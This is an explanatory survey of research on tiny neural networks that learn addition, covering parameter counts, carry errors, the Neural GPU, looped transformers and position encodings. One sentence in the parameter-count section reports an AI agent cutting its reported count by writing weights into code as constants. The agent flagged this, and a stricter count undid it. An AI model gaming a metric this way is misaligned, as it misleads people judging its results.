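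Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, trained the 57-parameter model, starting from another entrant's 242-parameter design. Most of the savings came from using the same parameters for several purposes. Three parameters describe an arc on which all ten digits lie, whereas a table with two independent numbers per digit would need 20. A 5 × 5 matrix became the product of a column and a row, which takes 10 parameters instead of 25. The model uses another 10-parameter matrix in three places. None of these savings could be planned far ahead. For example, sharing one set of scaling weights between all the normalisation steps ruined a model with 170 parameters but worked in one with 74.

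The choice of training sums mattered as much as the design. A column passes an incoming carry along only if its two digits add up to 9, which one pair in ten does, so a carry becomes ten times rarer in random sums with each extra column it must cross. Zarechnev therefore began with small numbers and made 80% of the early examples rich in carries. According to the *MicroAdder* code repository, this share then fell steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. An earlier schedule had removed the carry-heavy sums whenever accuracy rose, which repeatedly made accuracy fall and brought them back. About one random start in ten succeeded at 75 parameters under that schedule, compared with three out of three at 74 parameters under the step-based one. The improvement rests on only those three runs, however, and the repository lists just one successful start for the 57-parameter model.

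In a typical run, the model at first got 50–70% of single digits right but almost no whole answers. Exact match then jumped from 0 to over 90% within a few thousand steps. Zarechnev describes this as grokking that begins with memorisation, but the model can't have memorised whole sums. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 57 parameters hold about 205 bits, which isn't enough for six answers. In the early phase, the model more likely learned a rough rule for single columns that gets the carries wrong.

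Zarechnev estimates that a model that learns addition needs 1.43 times as many parameters as one set by hand, based on a comparison of a trained model with 57 parameters and hand-set models with 36 to 40. The ratio is almost 6 if the hand-set model has 10 parameters, and over 11 if it has 5.

### What the parameter count leaves out

These ratios depend a lot on what counts as a parameter. The 36-parameter model has 95 if every non-zero weight counts. Its designer later cut the count to 9 in a version of *TinyAdder* that generates its weights from a few shared numbers, but admits that this stretches the rules.

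A parameter count can miss weights that are written into the code. After the five-parameter adder, the next session of Ganesan's system got its count down to one in two and a half minutes by writing the other four weights into the program as constants. The agent flagged this as a risk in its report, and Ganesan's stricter count brought the number back to five. Ganesan also calls an earlier hand-set record of six disputed, and gives the previous best under strict counting as ten. A similar contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, counts frozen weights and most stored arrays as well as trainable parameters.

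Even a strict parameter count leaves out much of what makes these models work. The designer of the five-parameter adder chose the reversed digits, the padding and a position code that repeats every 11 places, which together solve the alignment problem without any counted parameters. The circle in the output formula supplies the wrap from 9 to 0. The trained model also starts with much of its structure already built, including a fixed position code with a period of ten digits, and Zarechnev needed twelve rounds of redesign to reach that structure. Its success shows that gradient descent can find the remaining weights inside a structure built for addition.

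Whether an adder has 5, 95 or 6,080 parameters, it is smaller than the full lookup table by a factor of more than 10^16.

### Eleven digits

A small adder may not work on numbers longer than those it was built for. The contest requires every entry to handle numbers of up to ten digits and doesn't reward handling longer ones. Arch222's *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder* presents a model with 22 hand-set parameters that got 100,000 test sums right, and describes longer numbers as "intentionally unsupported".

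The five-parameter adder would fail on eleven-digit operands because its position code repeats every 11 places, while an eleven-digit operand and its closing 0 take up 12. The first head would add each digit of the first operand to the digit one column too low in the second. Changing the period to 12 would fix this without adding parameters, and the steps for adding and carrying would work as before.

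That repair also has a limit, because a longer period makes the codes of neighbouring columns more alike. If the attention score is 60 times the cosine of the difference in phase, as Ganesan's description suggests, then for twenty-digit numbers each neighbouring column would get 7% as much weight as the correct one, enough to make many digits wrong. The design that holds the whole sum in one value would reach its limit at about 15 digits, where 64-bit arithmetic stops being exact.

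One person tried the board's trained 311-parameter model on 12345678900 + 1 and got 96913456789 instead of 12345678901. The output contains the correct run 3456789, but two places too far to the right. That looks like an alignment failure, although a single sum isn't enough to confirm it.

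## The same step at every digit: the Neural GPU and its successors

The five-parameter adder applies one rule to every column, but its designer supplied that rule. Several research groups have tried to train networks to learn such a rule. Their networks apply the same weights at every digit, or repeatedly for as many steps as the number has digits, so that a rule learned at the first column also works at the thousandth.

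### A machine with two states

The simplest device of this kind adds binary numbers column by column and stores only whether it is carrying a 1, so it has two states.

| Carry held | Digits in the column | Digit written | Carry held next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

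For 1011 + 0110, which is 11 + 6, the machine goes through these steps:

| Column | Carry held | Digits | Digit written | Carry held next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sixteens | 1 | none | 1 | – |

The answer is 10001, or 17 in decimal. The sixteen sums of two-digit binary numbers together use every row of the first table, so a learner restricted to two-state machines would not need longer examples.

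The task is harder for a neural network, which usually receives the operands one after the other and so must first bring matching digits together. Its memory also holds real numbers rather than exact 0s and 1s. Suppose a network passes each carry on at 97% of its strength and counts anything above 0.5 as a carry. The carry then survives 22 columns but is lost at the 23rd, so training on numbers of up to 20 digits would not reveal the flaw.

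### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, described the first network that learned long multiplication from short examples. The Neural GPU holds a grid of cells, with a row of four cells for each input symbol and 24 numbers in each cell. The symbols go into the first cell of each row. At every step, each cell takes new values from itself and its neighbours:

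s′ = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B)

Here s is the whole grid and ∗ is a convolution, which uses the same weights U at every cell. The network also uses convolutions to compute the gates u and r from the grid, and their values lie between 0 and 1. A cell keeps its old values where u is near 1 and takes new ones where u is near 0. The gate r controls how much of the old grid is used to compute the new values.

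Two such updates make one step. The network takes as many steps as there are input symbols and then reads the answer from the first cell of each row. Two 20-bit numbers and the sign between them make 41 symbols, so they take 41 steps, while two 2,000-bit numbers take 4,001. The network has about 30,000 weights in either case.

The growing number of steps matters most for multiplication. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. A network that passes once over the digits can't do that much work, but a grid with n rows that runs for n steps can. Mathematicians already knew that a grid of simple cells can multiply two numbers in time proportional to their length.

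Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on about 200,000 random examples with operands of up to 20 bits, written lowest digit first. They mostly moved on to longer numbers only when the network did well on shorter ones. Using identical weights at every step made the network hard to train, so they started by cycling through six sets of weights. They then applied a growing penalty on the differences between the sets, and finally averaged them into one. Without this technique, networks of the standard size had trouble fitting even the training examples for multiplication.

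The table gives exact-match scores. The two baselines are recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time. One stores symbols in a stack, and the other is an LSTM (a type with gated memory) with attention.

| Test | Neural GPU | Network with a stack | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
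| Addition, 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | – | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | – | 0% |

These are strong results for length generalisation, but each Neural GPU score comes from the best of 729 runs with different settings and random starts. Many runs handled 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few reached 2,000. Averaging the outputs of five models almost always gave perfect generalisation on binary tasks. With decimal digits, Kaiser and Sutskever could not get the network to learn long multiplication at all.

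### Why random tests miss long carries

A year later, *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) showed that even models with good scores failed systematically. The trained adders got more than 99% of long random sums right, but typically failed when a carry had to travel through more than about 20 binary columns.

Long carries are rare in random binary sums for the same reason as in decimal ones. Only half of binary columns (those with one 1 and one 0) pass on an incoming carry, so a carry gets through the next 20 columns about once in a million times. A quarter of columns (those with two 1s) start a carry, so only about one in 2,000 random sums of two 2,000-bit numbers contains a carry that long. A network that failed only on these sums would still score about 99.95%, and would more likely than not make no errors on a test of 1,000 random sums.

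Training on sums with long carries didn't solve the problem. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could travel further than that, and networks trained this way usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30. This is consistent with the carry weakening a little in every column, as in the 97% example, but Price and colleagues don't establish the cause.

They also trained a decimal adder from 1,121 random starts and measured the carry length at which each network began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, this length was between 7 and 9 digits. Nearly all the others reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. They roughly extrapolated that finding a network that handles 1,000-digit carries this way would take 200 million attempts.

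Networks that multiplied random 100-digit numbers almost perfectly could answer 2 × 2 but fail when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits padded this way. Random 100-digit numbers practically never start with 99 zeros, so random tests again miss the problem. Networks trained from different random starts failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several networks could remove these errors, but every network failed on long carries.

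### Better training, but still a few wrong bits

Price and colleagues got the Neural GPU to learn decimal multiplication by making it larger and training it first in base 2, then in base 4 and finally in base 10. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, made training far more reliable. They replaced the smooth tanh and sigmoid with piecewise-linear versions that reach their limits exactly, and added a penalty to stop units getting stuck at those limits. With the smooth functions, the network fitted the training set easily but generalised poorly. This is at least consistent with the idea that a value exactly at its limit is better preserved over repeated steps than one that is only close to it.

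After training on products of numbers up to 20 bits long, all five networks got nearly every bit right for 200-bit numbers. At 2,000 bits, all five got more than 90% of bits right and two got more than 99%, though even 99% accuracy leaves about 40 wrong bits in a 4,000-bit answer. The best network gave only 19 wrong answers out of 1,024 at that length. Sharing the same step across all digits had let the networks generalise to much longer numbers, but most of the five still made a few mistakes on short inputs, sometimes on products from the training set.

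### A proof of exact learning

A proof can establish that a network is right on every input, which tests can't do. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that gradient descent can, with high probability, teach very wide networks with one hidden layer to add and multiply binary numbers exactly. Each network learns one step of an algorithm, and a loop outside the network rounds the output and feeds it back in as the next input.

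Their method for addition treats all columns at once. It adds the two digits in each column without carrying, notes a carry wherever both digits are 1, and moves each carry one column to the left, where it takes the place of the second operand's digit. For the sum from before, this gives

1011 + 0110 → 1101 + 0100 → 1001 + 1000 → 0001 + 10000 → 10001

In decimal, the stages are 11 + 6, 13 + 4, 9 + 8 and 1 + 16, which all equal 17. The process ends when no carries remain.

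The training examples are the local rules of this method, such as "if both digits in column 3 are 1, write 0 and note a carry". Each column needs four rules, three for its digits (a column with two 0s needs none) and one for moving a carry. Ten-bit addition therefore takes 40 examples, although there are more than a million possible pairs of operands. Each example activates one rule, but a real sum can activate several at once, so the proof has to show that the rules don't interfere.

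In the limit of infinite width, the average output for each bit over many random starts has a simple form:

w₁ × (active rules that set the bit) + w₀ × (inactive rules that set the bit)

The weight w₁ is positive, and w₀ is zero or negative. If the bit should be 0, no active rule sets it, so the average can't be positive. If the bit should be 1, exactly one active rule sets it. At most one inactive rule sets the same bit, and the proof holds for any number below four, so the average stays positive. So the sign of the average always gives the right bit.

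A person has to divide the algorithm into steps, write every rule and build the loop. The inputs must also be encoded as vectors so that those of any two rules are at right angles. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and very small training steps. A single network's output varies randomly around the average, so the guarantee applies to the averaged output of an ensemble, and the number of networks needed grows with the square of the number of bits. Back de Luca and colleagues trained real networks, with 50,000 hidden units each, only on the simpler task of rearranging bits. For addition and multiplication they calculated what infinitely wide networks would do.

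The result covers every pair of operands of a fixed length, but not longer ones. Each column has its own inputs and its own four rules, so an eleventh bit requires new examples and retraining. The network repeats its step over time, but nothing it learns about one column carries over to the next.

### Copying an expert's steps

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, removed the limit on length by letting a small network move along the numbers. Their differentiable finite-state transducer works on a grid of symbols, much like a person at a blackboard. At every step it reads one symbol x, writes a symbol in its place, and moves one cell or stays put. Its memory is a vector h, and each possible symbol has its own three tables of weights, A, B and C:

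next memory = A(x) h

symbol to write = largest entry of B(x) h

move = largest entry of C(x) h

Since the same tables apply at every cell, the network has no built-in maximum length.

During training, the network learns the method from a hand-written expert program, not from sums and answers. It learns to predict every symbol the program writes and every move the program makes during the calculation.

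| Task | Training examples | Longest operand in training | Longest operand tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3 digits | 3,850 digits |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 digits | 2,450 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 digits | 600 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 180 digits |

Papazov and colleagues found no errors in their best models at any of these lengths, and stopped only because the computer ran out of memory. The longest additions took about 30 million steps, compared with at most 70 in training.

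The tests at each length used only ten random pairs of numbers, plus every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 777 and 555. None of the repeated-digit sums has a carry that travels through several columns, because each column either creates its own carry or never receives one. The tests therefore hardly covered long carries, on which the Neural GPU failed. Long carries may be less of a problem here, because the agent must already keep its memory intact over thousands of moves for every digit.

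The expert's steps reveal most of the algorithm. They show which digits belong together, in what order to add them and where to write the result. The network has to discover only what the expert remembers between steps, such as whether it is carrying a 1. Papazov and colleagues also hint at the size of that memory by giving h exactly as many entries as the expert has internal states, from 12 for binary addition to 108 for decimal multiplication. They defend step-by-step training by arguing that no learner can identify every computable function from inputs and answers alone. That is true in general, but training on answers alone worked well for the Neural GPU on binary addition.

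### Looped transformers

An ordinary transformer uses the same weights at every position, but it has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential operations before producing a digit. A looped transformer applies the same few layers repeatedly and can use more repetitions for longer numbers.

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, trained such a network on binary sums with fewer than 20 digits per operand. For n-digit operands, the network ran n loops and then produced all the answer digits at once. It received the original input again at every loop and had no position encoding. The training loss depended only on the final answer, but a nine-digit sum had to be right after nine loops and a ten-digit sum after ten, which encourages the network to learn a similar, reusable step for each loop. Fan and colleagues show that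 a loop much like the one in the exact-learning proof, which adds without carrying and then shifts the carries, would solve the task in n + 1 rounds.

The looped network was still almost perfect about ten digits beyond the trained range, where ordinary transformers failed. The researchers set the number of loops during training. At test time they could also run the network for many loops and take the answer from the loop where it was most confident, which worked well for addition.

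### When to stop

Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) show in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* that the number of loops used in training affects what the network learns, as well as when it stops. They repeated the binary addition experiment with 32 random starts, again training on fewer than 20 digits and testing on 20 to 60. The table gives average exact-match scores over the longer sums. The "best loop" column gives the score at the most accurate loop, picked using the right answer, so it measures whether the network ever reaches that answer. The next column uses a stopping rule that doesn't need the answer.

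| Loops in training, for n digits | Best loop | Actual stopping rule | Spread between runs (standard deviation of best-loop score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| n | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| Random, within 5 of n | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

All these networks could have fitted a general rule, and some runs with a fixed number of loops stayed accurate on much longer sums. Others did equally well in training, but their accuracy collapsed soon after 20 digits. Varying the number of loops made the runs more alike, probably because the network could no longer rely on one exact stopping point. But consistent runs can still use the wrong method. On a copying task, learned stopping gave the most consistent runs but the lowest best-loop accuracy.

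*Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition* (Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes a one-layer looped transformer that decides separately for each decimal digit when to stop. At every loop the network computes a probability of stopping, and training weights the error at each loop by the chance that the network stops there. Operands and answers were written lowest digit first, which suits the direction of the carries.

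| Longest operand in training | Exact match above 99% up to |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 13 digits |
| 20 digits | 34 digits |
| 40 digits | 72 digits |

Each digit's correct value became readable inside the network at a later loop than the previous digit's, so the network seems to have worked through the columns in order. It was about as accurate on sums with long carries as on others until it neared its limit. A version with a fixed 40 loops learned the trained lengths but did much worse on longer ones, although this comparison rests on a single run.

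It is hard to say why learned stopping helps. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the stopping probabilities both weight the errors in training and end the computation at test time. Ibrahimli and colleagues' fixed-loop version removed both roles at once, so it can't separate their effects.

More loops don't extend the range indefinitely either. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined looped transformers on other step-by-step tasks, such as following a chain of relations between entities. The networks reused a learned step beyond the trained length, but their internal state gradually degraded and they seldom corrected errors. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees for how far a trained loop can extrapolate and when extra repetitions start to do harm.

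### Reach in exchange for help

These systems work far beyond the lengths they were trained on because a designer built in the repetition, and often the steps to repeat as well. With the expert's steps, training on three-digit examples was enough to add numbers with thousands of digits. The Neural GPU was given only the repetition. It needed 20-bit examples and hundreds of runs to produce a few networks that worked at 2,000 bits, and even these had trouble with long carries. The looped transformers that learned when to stop reached not quite double their trained length. The formats and tests differ too much for a strict ranking, but systems given more help generally worked further beyond their training lengths.

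The help also has to suit the operation. Price and colleagues found that lining up the digits of the two operands made addition easier for the Neural GPU but multiplication harder. One loop per digit suits addition because a known algorithm takes about that many steps. The training method of Fan and colleagues requires the number of loops for every example, and doesn't cover tasks that need several different loops in succession. For a problem nobody knows how to solve, a designer would have to guess both how to arrange the digits and how many loops to use.

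## From two digits to three: a small transformer's failure taken apart

An ordinary transformer has no built-in loop over the digits, and it often fails at addition as soon as the numbers are one digit longer than those it was trained on. Shintani analysed one such failure by training very small transformers on all 10,000 two-digit sums, testing them on three-digit sums, and repairing one kind of error at a time.

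### The network and its five tests

The network is a version of microGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It has one layer with four attention heads and represents each character as a vector of 16 numbers, so it has only a few thousand parameters. Every number in the arithmetic is padded with zeros to a fixed width.

| Test | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums | 49+07=056 | nothing, since training includes them all |
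| New layout | 049+007=0056 | the same sums with extra zeros |
| No carry into the hundreds | 241+320=0561 | operands with a hundreds digit |
| Carry into the hundreds | 289+173=0462 | a hundreds digit plus a carry |
| Carry into the thousands | 782+289=1071 | an answer above 999 |

Each test has 1,000 sums, and the scores below are exact-match averages over five random starts unless stated otherwise.

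The tens column of the training sums covers all 200 column cases, while the ones column covers only the 100 without an incoming carry. In 289 + 173, for instance, the hundreds column adds 2, 1 and a carry, as the tens column does in 29 + 13. A network that fails on 289 + 173 has therefore been trained on every column calculation the sum requires, but never on one in the hundreds place.

### Why a random hold-out misleads

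Shintani's column-table program, which reassembles known column cases, shows how little it takes to pass a random hold-out test. A second version can also swap the operands, so it can use 8 + 3 if 3 + 8 is missing.

| Sums withheld from training | Column table | Column table with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 100% | 100% |
| Certain pairs of ones digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| Certain tens digits with a carry | 0% | 70.1% |
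| One order of the operands | 9.1% | 100% |
| Carry chains | 0% | 0% |

Swapping doesn't help with carry chains, because a sum has the same carries in either order.

These splits remove column cases from training, so the program has nothing to look up, while the three-digit tests keep every case in training and change only where the network must apply it. A random hold-out neither removes cases nor changes where the network must apply them.

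In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) found the same gap in a trained network. They trained a small GPT on 10,000 random three-digit sums, about 1% of all possible pairs. The model soon got almost every held-out three-digit sum right, but it scored zero on longer sums throughout training.

### 49+07 written as 049+007

Shintani's network got 92.0% of the two-digit sums right. When the same sums were written with extra zeros, its score fell to 0.08%, although neither the numbers nor the carries had changed.

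Extra zeros move almost every character. In a two-digit string the third character is always the plus sign, but in 049+007 it is a 9. The answer starts at the ninth character instead of the seventh, and the last three characters are at positions that no two-digit string reaches. The network has a learned vector for each position, so it receives familiar digits with the wrong position vectors or with untrained ones.

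Shintani compared six ways of handling this. "Coupled" positions mark digits by their place value, and the digit-aware and symmetry-aware schemes also build some arithmetic structure into the positions.

| Network | Two-digit sums | New layout, whole answer | New layout, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned positions | 92.0% | 0.08% | 20.1% |
| Learned positions, trained on both layouts | 58.9% | 44.3% | 85.4% |
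| Coupled positions | 79.9% | 0% | 33.2% |
| Digit-aware positions | 42.9% | 0.02% | 13.3% |
| Symmetry-aware positions | 74.8% | 0% | 35.7% |
| No positions | 9.4% | 0.06% | 8.1% |

Training on the new layout was the only thing that made much difference. Two of the position schemes raised the share of correct characters, but not enough to get whole answers right.

The 44.3% is a score on sums the network had already seen, because it trained on all 10,000 sums in both layouts. It still got more than half of them wrong in the new layout, and its score on the old layout fell by a third. A network this small evidently has trouble learning both. The comparison is also weak evidence against the position schemes, since Shintani used simplified versions and the digit-aware network failed on most of its own training sums. With the full versions, larger networks can add numbers much longer than those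 in training.

### The hundreds place as a carry flag

After training on both layouts, the model still scored 0% on genuine three-digit sums. The training data may explain why. When both operands are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 otherwise, so a network can fit all the training sums by using the hundreds place only to record that carry. This rule gives a hundreds digit of 0 instead of 5 for 241 + 320, and 1 instead of 4 for 289 + 173.

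Shintani tested this on a network with both layouts and coupled positions by comparing its pre-softmax scores for the flag digit and the correct digit. A positive lead in the table means that the flag digit scored higher. One group of networks received extra targeted examples, and a control group received the same amount of extra training on sums it had already learned.

| | No extra data | Familiar sums added | Targeted sums added |
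|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the flag digit on three sets of probe sums | +288, +99, +239 | +336, +102, +272 | −110, −105, −30 |
| Exact match, no carry into hundreds | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Exact match, carry into hundreds | 0% | 0.02% | 4.5% |
| Exact match, carry into thousands | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The control was needed because extra data also means extra training, which might have improved the network whatever the data contained. More practice with familiar sums slightly strengthened the wrong rule, while the targeted sums reversed it. The content of the data must therefore account for the change, but the control can't show which part mattered. The targeted sums must include hundreds digits other than 0 and 1, so seeing such digits may have been enough.

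The three-digit network of Xu and colleagues gives independent support for the carry flag. Its format always left room for five digits, so longer operands did not shift any characters. It answered 1,349 + 2,705 with 1,054, the correct answer to 349 + 705. For every pair of operands below 10,000, its output matched

(a mod 1,000) + (b mod 1,000)

where "mod 1,000" keeps the last three digits. The 1 in 1,054 is the carry from the hundreds column, and the thousands digits of the operands have no effect.

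Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, derive this formula for transformers with learned absolute positions. Their informal proof assumes unlimited training. In training, the place just above the longest operands holds only 0 or 1, so the network learns to write only those digits there. It learns to write 0 in all higher places.

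Modular addition provides a check of the formula. Xu and colleagues trained networks on four-digit operands and tested them on up to nine digits. With modulus 100, accuracy was 100% at every length, because the ignored digits don't affect the answer. With modulus 101, accuracy fell from 100% on four digits to 0% on five and about 1% on six to nine.

The formula even predicts the difference between five-digit and six-digit operands. Dividing 10,000 by 101 leaves a remainder of 1, so each ignored ten thousand shifts the correct answer by 1. With five-digit operands, the ignored digits add up to between 1 and 18, which always makes the answer wrong. With six-digit operands, they can add up to as much as 198, and about once in a hundred sums they total 101 and the answer is right by accident.

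### Correct upper digits, wrong lower digits

After the targeted training, Shintani's network got the first two answer digits right in 69% of the three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, up from 0.02%. But when it got those two digits right, it got both of the last two right only 5% of the time. For 241 + 320 = 0561, the network might now write 05 but follow it with something other than 61.

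Shintani then compared four sets of additional training data, all the same size and all starting from the same network.

| Data added | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Upper digits only | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Lower digits only | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits following the correct upper digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

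Extra practice with the lower digits helped more than extra practice with the upper digits, which barely helped. The gain was largest when the examples tied the lower digits to the correct upper digits. With that training data, when the first two digits were right, the whole answer was right about 75% of the time, compared with 45–50% for the control. A larger network, with two layers and 32 numbers per character, gave the same ranking and reached 72–75% on the three tests.

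The control group's scores range from 31% to 42%, although the network had scored at most 4.5% after the carry repair. Some training between the two experiments must have produced most of the increase, but the comparison of the four data sets doesn't separate the causes of the rise.

This stage may also depend on the order of the answer digits. The network of Xu and colleagues that ignored the thousands digits still got the last three digits right. It wrote the ones digit first, so those three were finished before it reached the unfamiliar thousands place. Shintani's network has to write the unfamiliar hundreds digit first and continue from there.

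### The error in the tens digit

In the larger network, most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit. Among wrong answers whose first two digits were right, 95–97% were wrong only in the tens digit. Shintani ran a further experiment with ten random starts and two kinds of data aimed at this digit. On sums with a carry into the thousands, the better kind raised exact match from 66.4% to 82.2% and beat the control in nine of the ten starts. On sums with a carry into the hundreds but not the thousands, the other kind was ahead by 0.3 points.

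Shintani calls the remaining problem a "carry-conditioned tens-sign error". In the control group, the tens digit was on average 2.1 too low when the tens column did not carry (on sums without a carry into the thousands) and 1.3 too high when it did.

Random mistakes would produce much the same pattern, so the direction of the errors doesn't reveal a specific faulty rule. If a column doesn't carry, its correct digit averages about 6, so most of the possible wrong digits are lower. If it carries, the correct digit averages about 3, and most are higher. A wrong digit chosen at random would be about 1.8 too low on average in the first case and about 1.8 too high in the second. The success of the targeted data doesn't depend on how the errors are interpreted.

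### How firm the four stages are

Shintani changed the positions, the training data and eventually the size of the network between experiments, so the four stages don't show one network failing in a fixed sequence. Each repair made the next error easier to see. When a network nearly always gets the hundreds digit wrong, there are almost no cases for measuring whether it can attach the right lower digits to a correct hundreds digit. The stages might have looked different if Shintani had made the repairs in another order.

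All four stages come from one author's experiments with tiny networks. The carry flag has the best support, because Xu and colleagues found it in other networks and can explain it from the training data. The final 82.2% is weak evidence of length generalisation from two digits, because the repairs exposed the network to cases from the wider range.

### How small transformers handle carries

Other researchers have looked inside transformers that add well at their trained length. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer network that adds five-digit numbers and writes the answer from the left. For each of the middle answer digits, its three attention heads collect information from three neighbouring columns:

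- The digit's own column supplies the last digit of its sum, with ten possible values.
- The next column to the right either carries by itself, adds up to 9, or does neither.
- The column after that either carries or doesn't.

These make 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez suggest that the rest of the layer stores the answer digit for each. They didn't test the stored table directly, but the results of switching off the heads one at a time fitted their account. When they switched off the head for the digit's own column, the error on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Switching off either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

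In 45 + 55 = 100, the carry from the ones column passes through a tens column that adds up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on the ones column, two places away. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry passes through two such columns, so the thousands digit depends on the ones column, three places away. The network handled the first kind of sum well but was unreliable on the second.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, report that the one-layer network makes 12,621 errors per million sums and answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. In this example it misses the carry into the hundreds, which has to pass through only one column that adds up to 9, so the network sometimes fails even within the three-column window.

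More examples of long carries made the one-layer network learn faster but did not lower its final error. Extra attention heads did not lower the error either, but a second layer did. A single layer can be enough if the network writes the ones digit first, as the five-parameter adder does.

Quirke and colleagues found that the two-layer networks, which write the answer from left to right, handle long carries by classing each column as carrying, not carrying or uncertain. A column is uncertain when its digits add up to 9, and it then takes the state of the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens columns are both uncertain, but the ones column carries because 5 + 8 = 13. The tens and hundreds columns therefore carry too, so the network writes 1 first, then 003.

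Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of the training examples to make long carries and other rare cases more common. Their two-layer addition networks, each trained and tested on numbers of a single length between five and thirteen digits, then made at most three errors in a million random sums. These results show that training can find an accurate method for carries, but not whether that method works on numbers longer than those in training.

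*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) shows that a network can have separate parts for adding and carrying and still fail on longer numbers. In a two-layer network for three-digit sums, the first layer mostly adds matching digits and the second works out the carries. When Kruthoff switched off the final part of the second layer, 86–100% of the digits that needed a carry came out exactly one too low, while at least 89% of the other digits stayed correct.

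Similar networks with room for six digits, trained only on three-digit sums, got 10–15% of six-digit sums right. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training set made them almost perfect at that length. One network trained only on three-digit sums seemed to have all the parts it needed around epoch 500, but lost its ability on longer sums as training continued. Kruthoff trained the epoch-500 version for 50 more epochs on 500 six-digit sums. It then got 94% of six-digit and 97% of three-digit sums right, although its weights had changed very little.

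These results fit the view that three-digit data do not determine how a network uses the higher places, but that a few longer examples can. They also suggest that some of the later stages in Shintani's experiment come from the size and design of Shintani's networks, because Kruthoff's networks did not need separate repairs for carries, lower digits and tens.

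## Longer sums: position encodings that take addition past the trained length

Transformers that have learned short sums usually need a few longer examples before they can add longer numbers. Several research groups have tried to avoid this need by changing how they write a sum or how they encode each digit's position. The best of these changes let transformers trained on sums of up to 30 digits add 200-digit numbers, though they also do part of the task for the network.

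### Place values written next to the digits

In *Investigating the Limitations of the Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained T5, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, to add numbers written in several formats. The version in the table had 220 million parameters and was trained on only 1,000 sums for each maximum length. All the scores are for lengths covered in training.

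| Format | 832 in this format | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 832 | 0% from 5 digits |
| Separate digits | 8 3 2 | falls to 0% at 15 digits |
| Padded to a fixed width | 0 8 3 2 | about 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, fails at 20 |
| Powers of ten | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |

T5 splits numbers in ordinary notation irregularly. It might split 132 into 1 and 32, but 232 into 23 and 2. Separating the digits avoids this, but the network still has to count the digits to the right of each one to find its place value. Writing each digit with its power of ten makes the counting unnecessary. With ten million training sums, almost every format exceeded 99.9% accuracy on 30-digit numbers, so the format mainly affected how much data the network needed.

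The powers of ten helped much less beyond the trained length. Models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, all trained on up to 15 digits, scored 0% on 20-digit sums. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that models cannot learn an addition rule that works at any length, however much data or however many parameters they have. Their own results were a little better than this conclusion suggests. After training on up to 50 digits, the 3-billion model got 98.8% of 60-digit sums right, the 770-million model 44.2% and the 220-million model 86.2%. The 220-million model may have beaten the 770-million model by chance, because drawing a different set of training sums changed such scores by 20 to 40 points.

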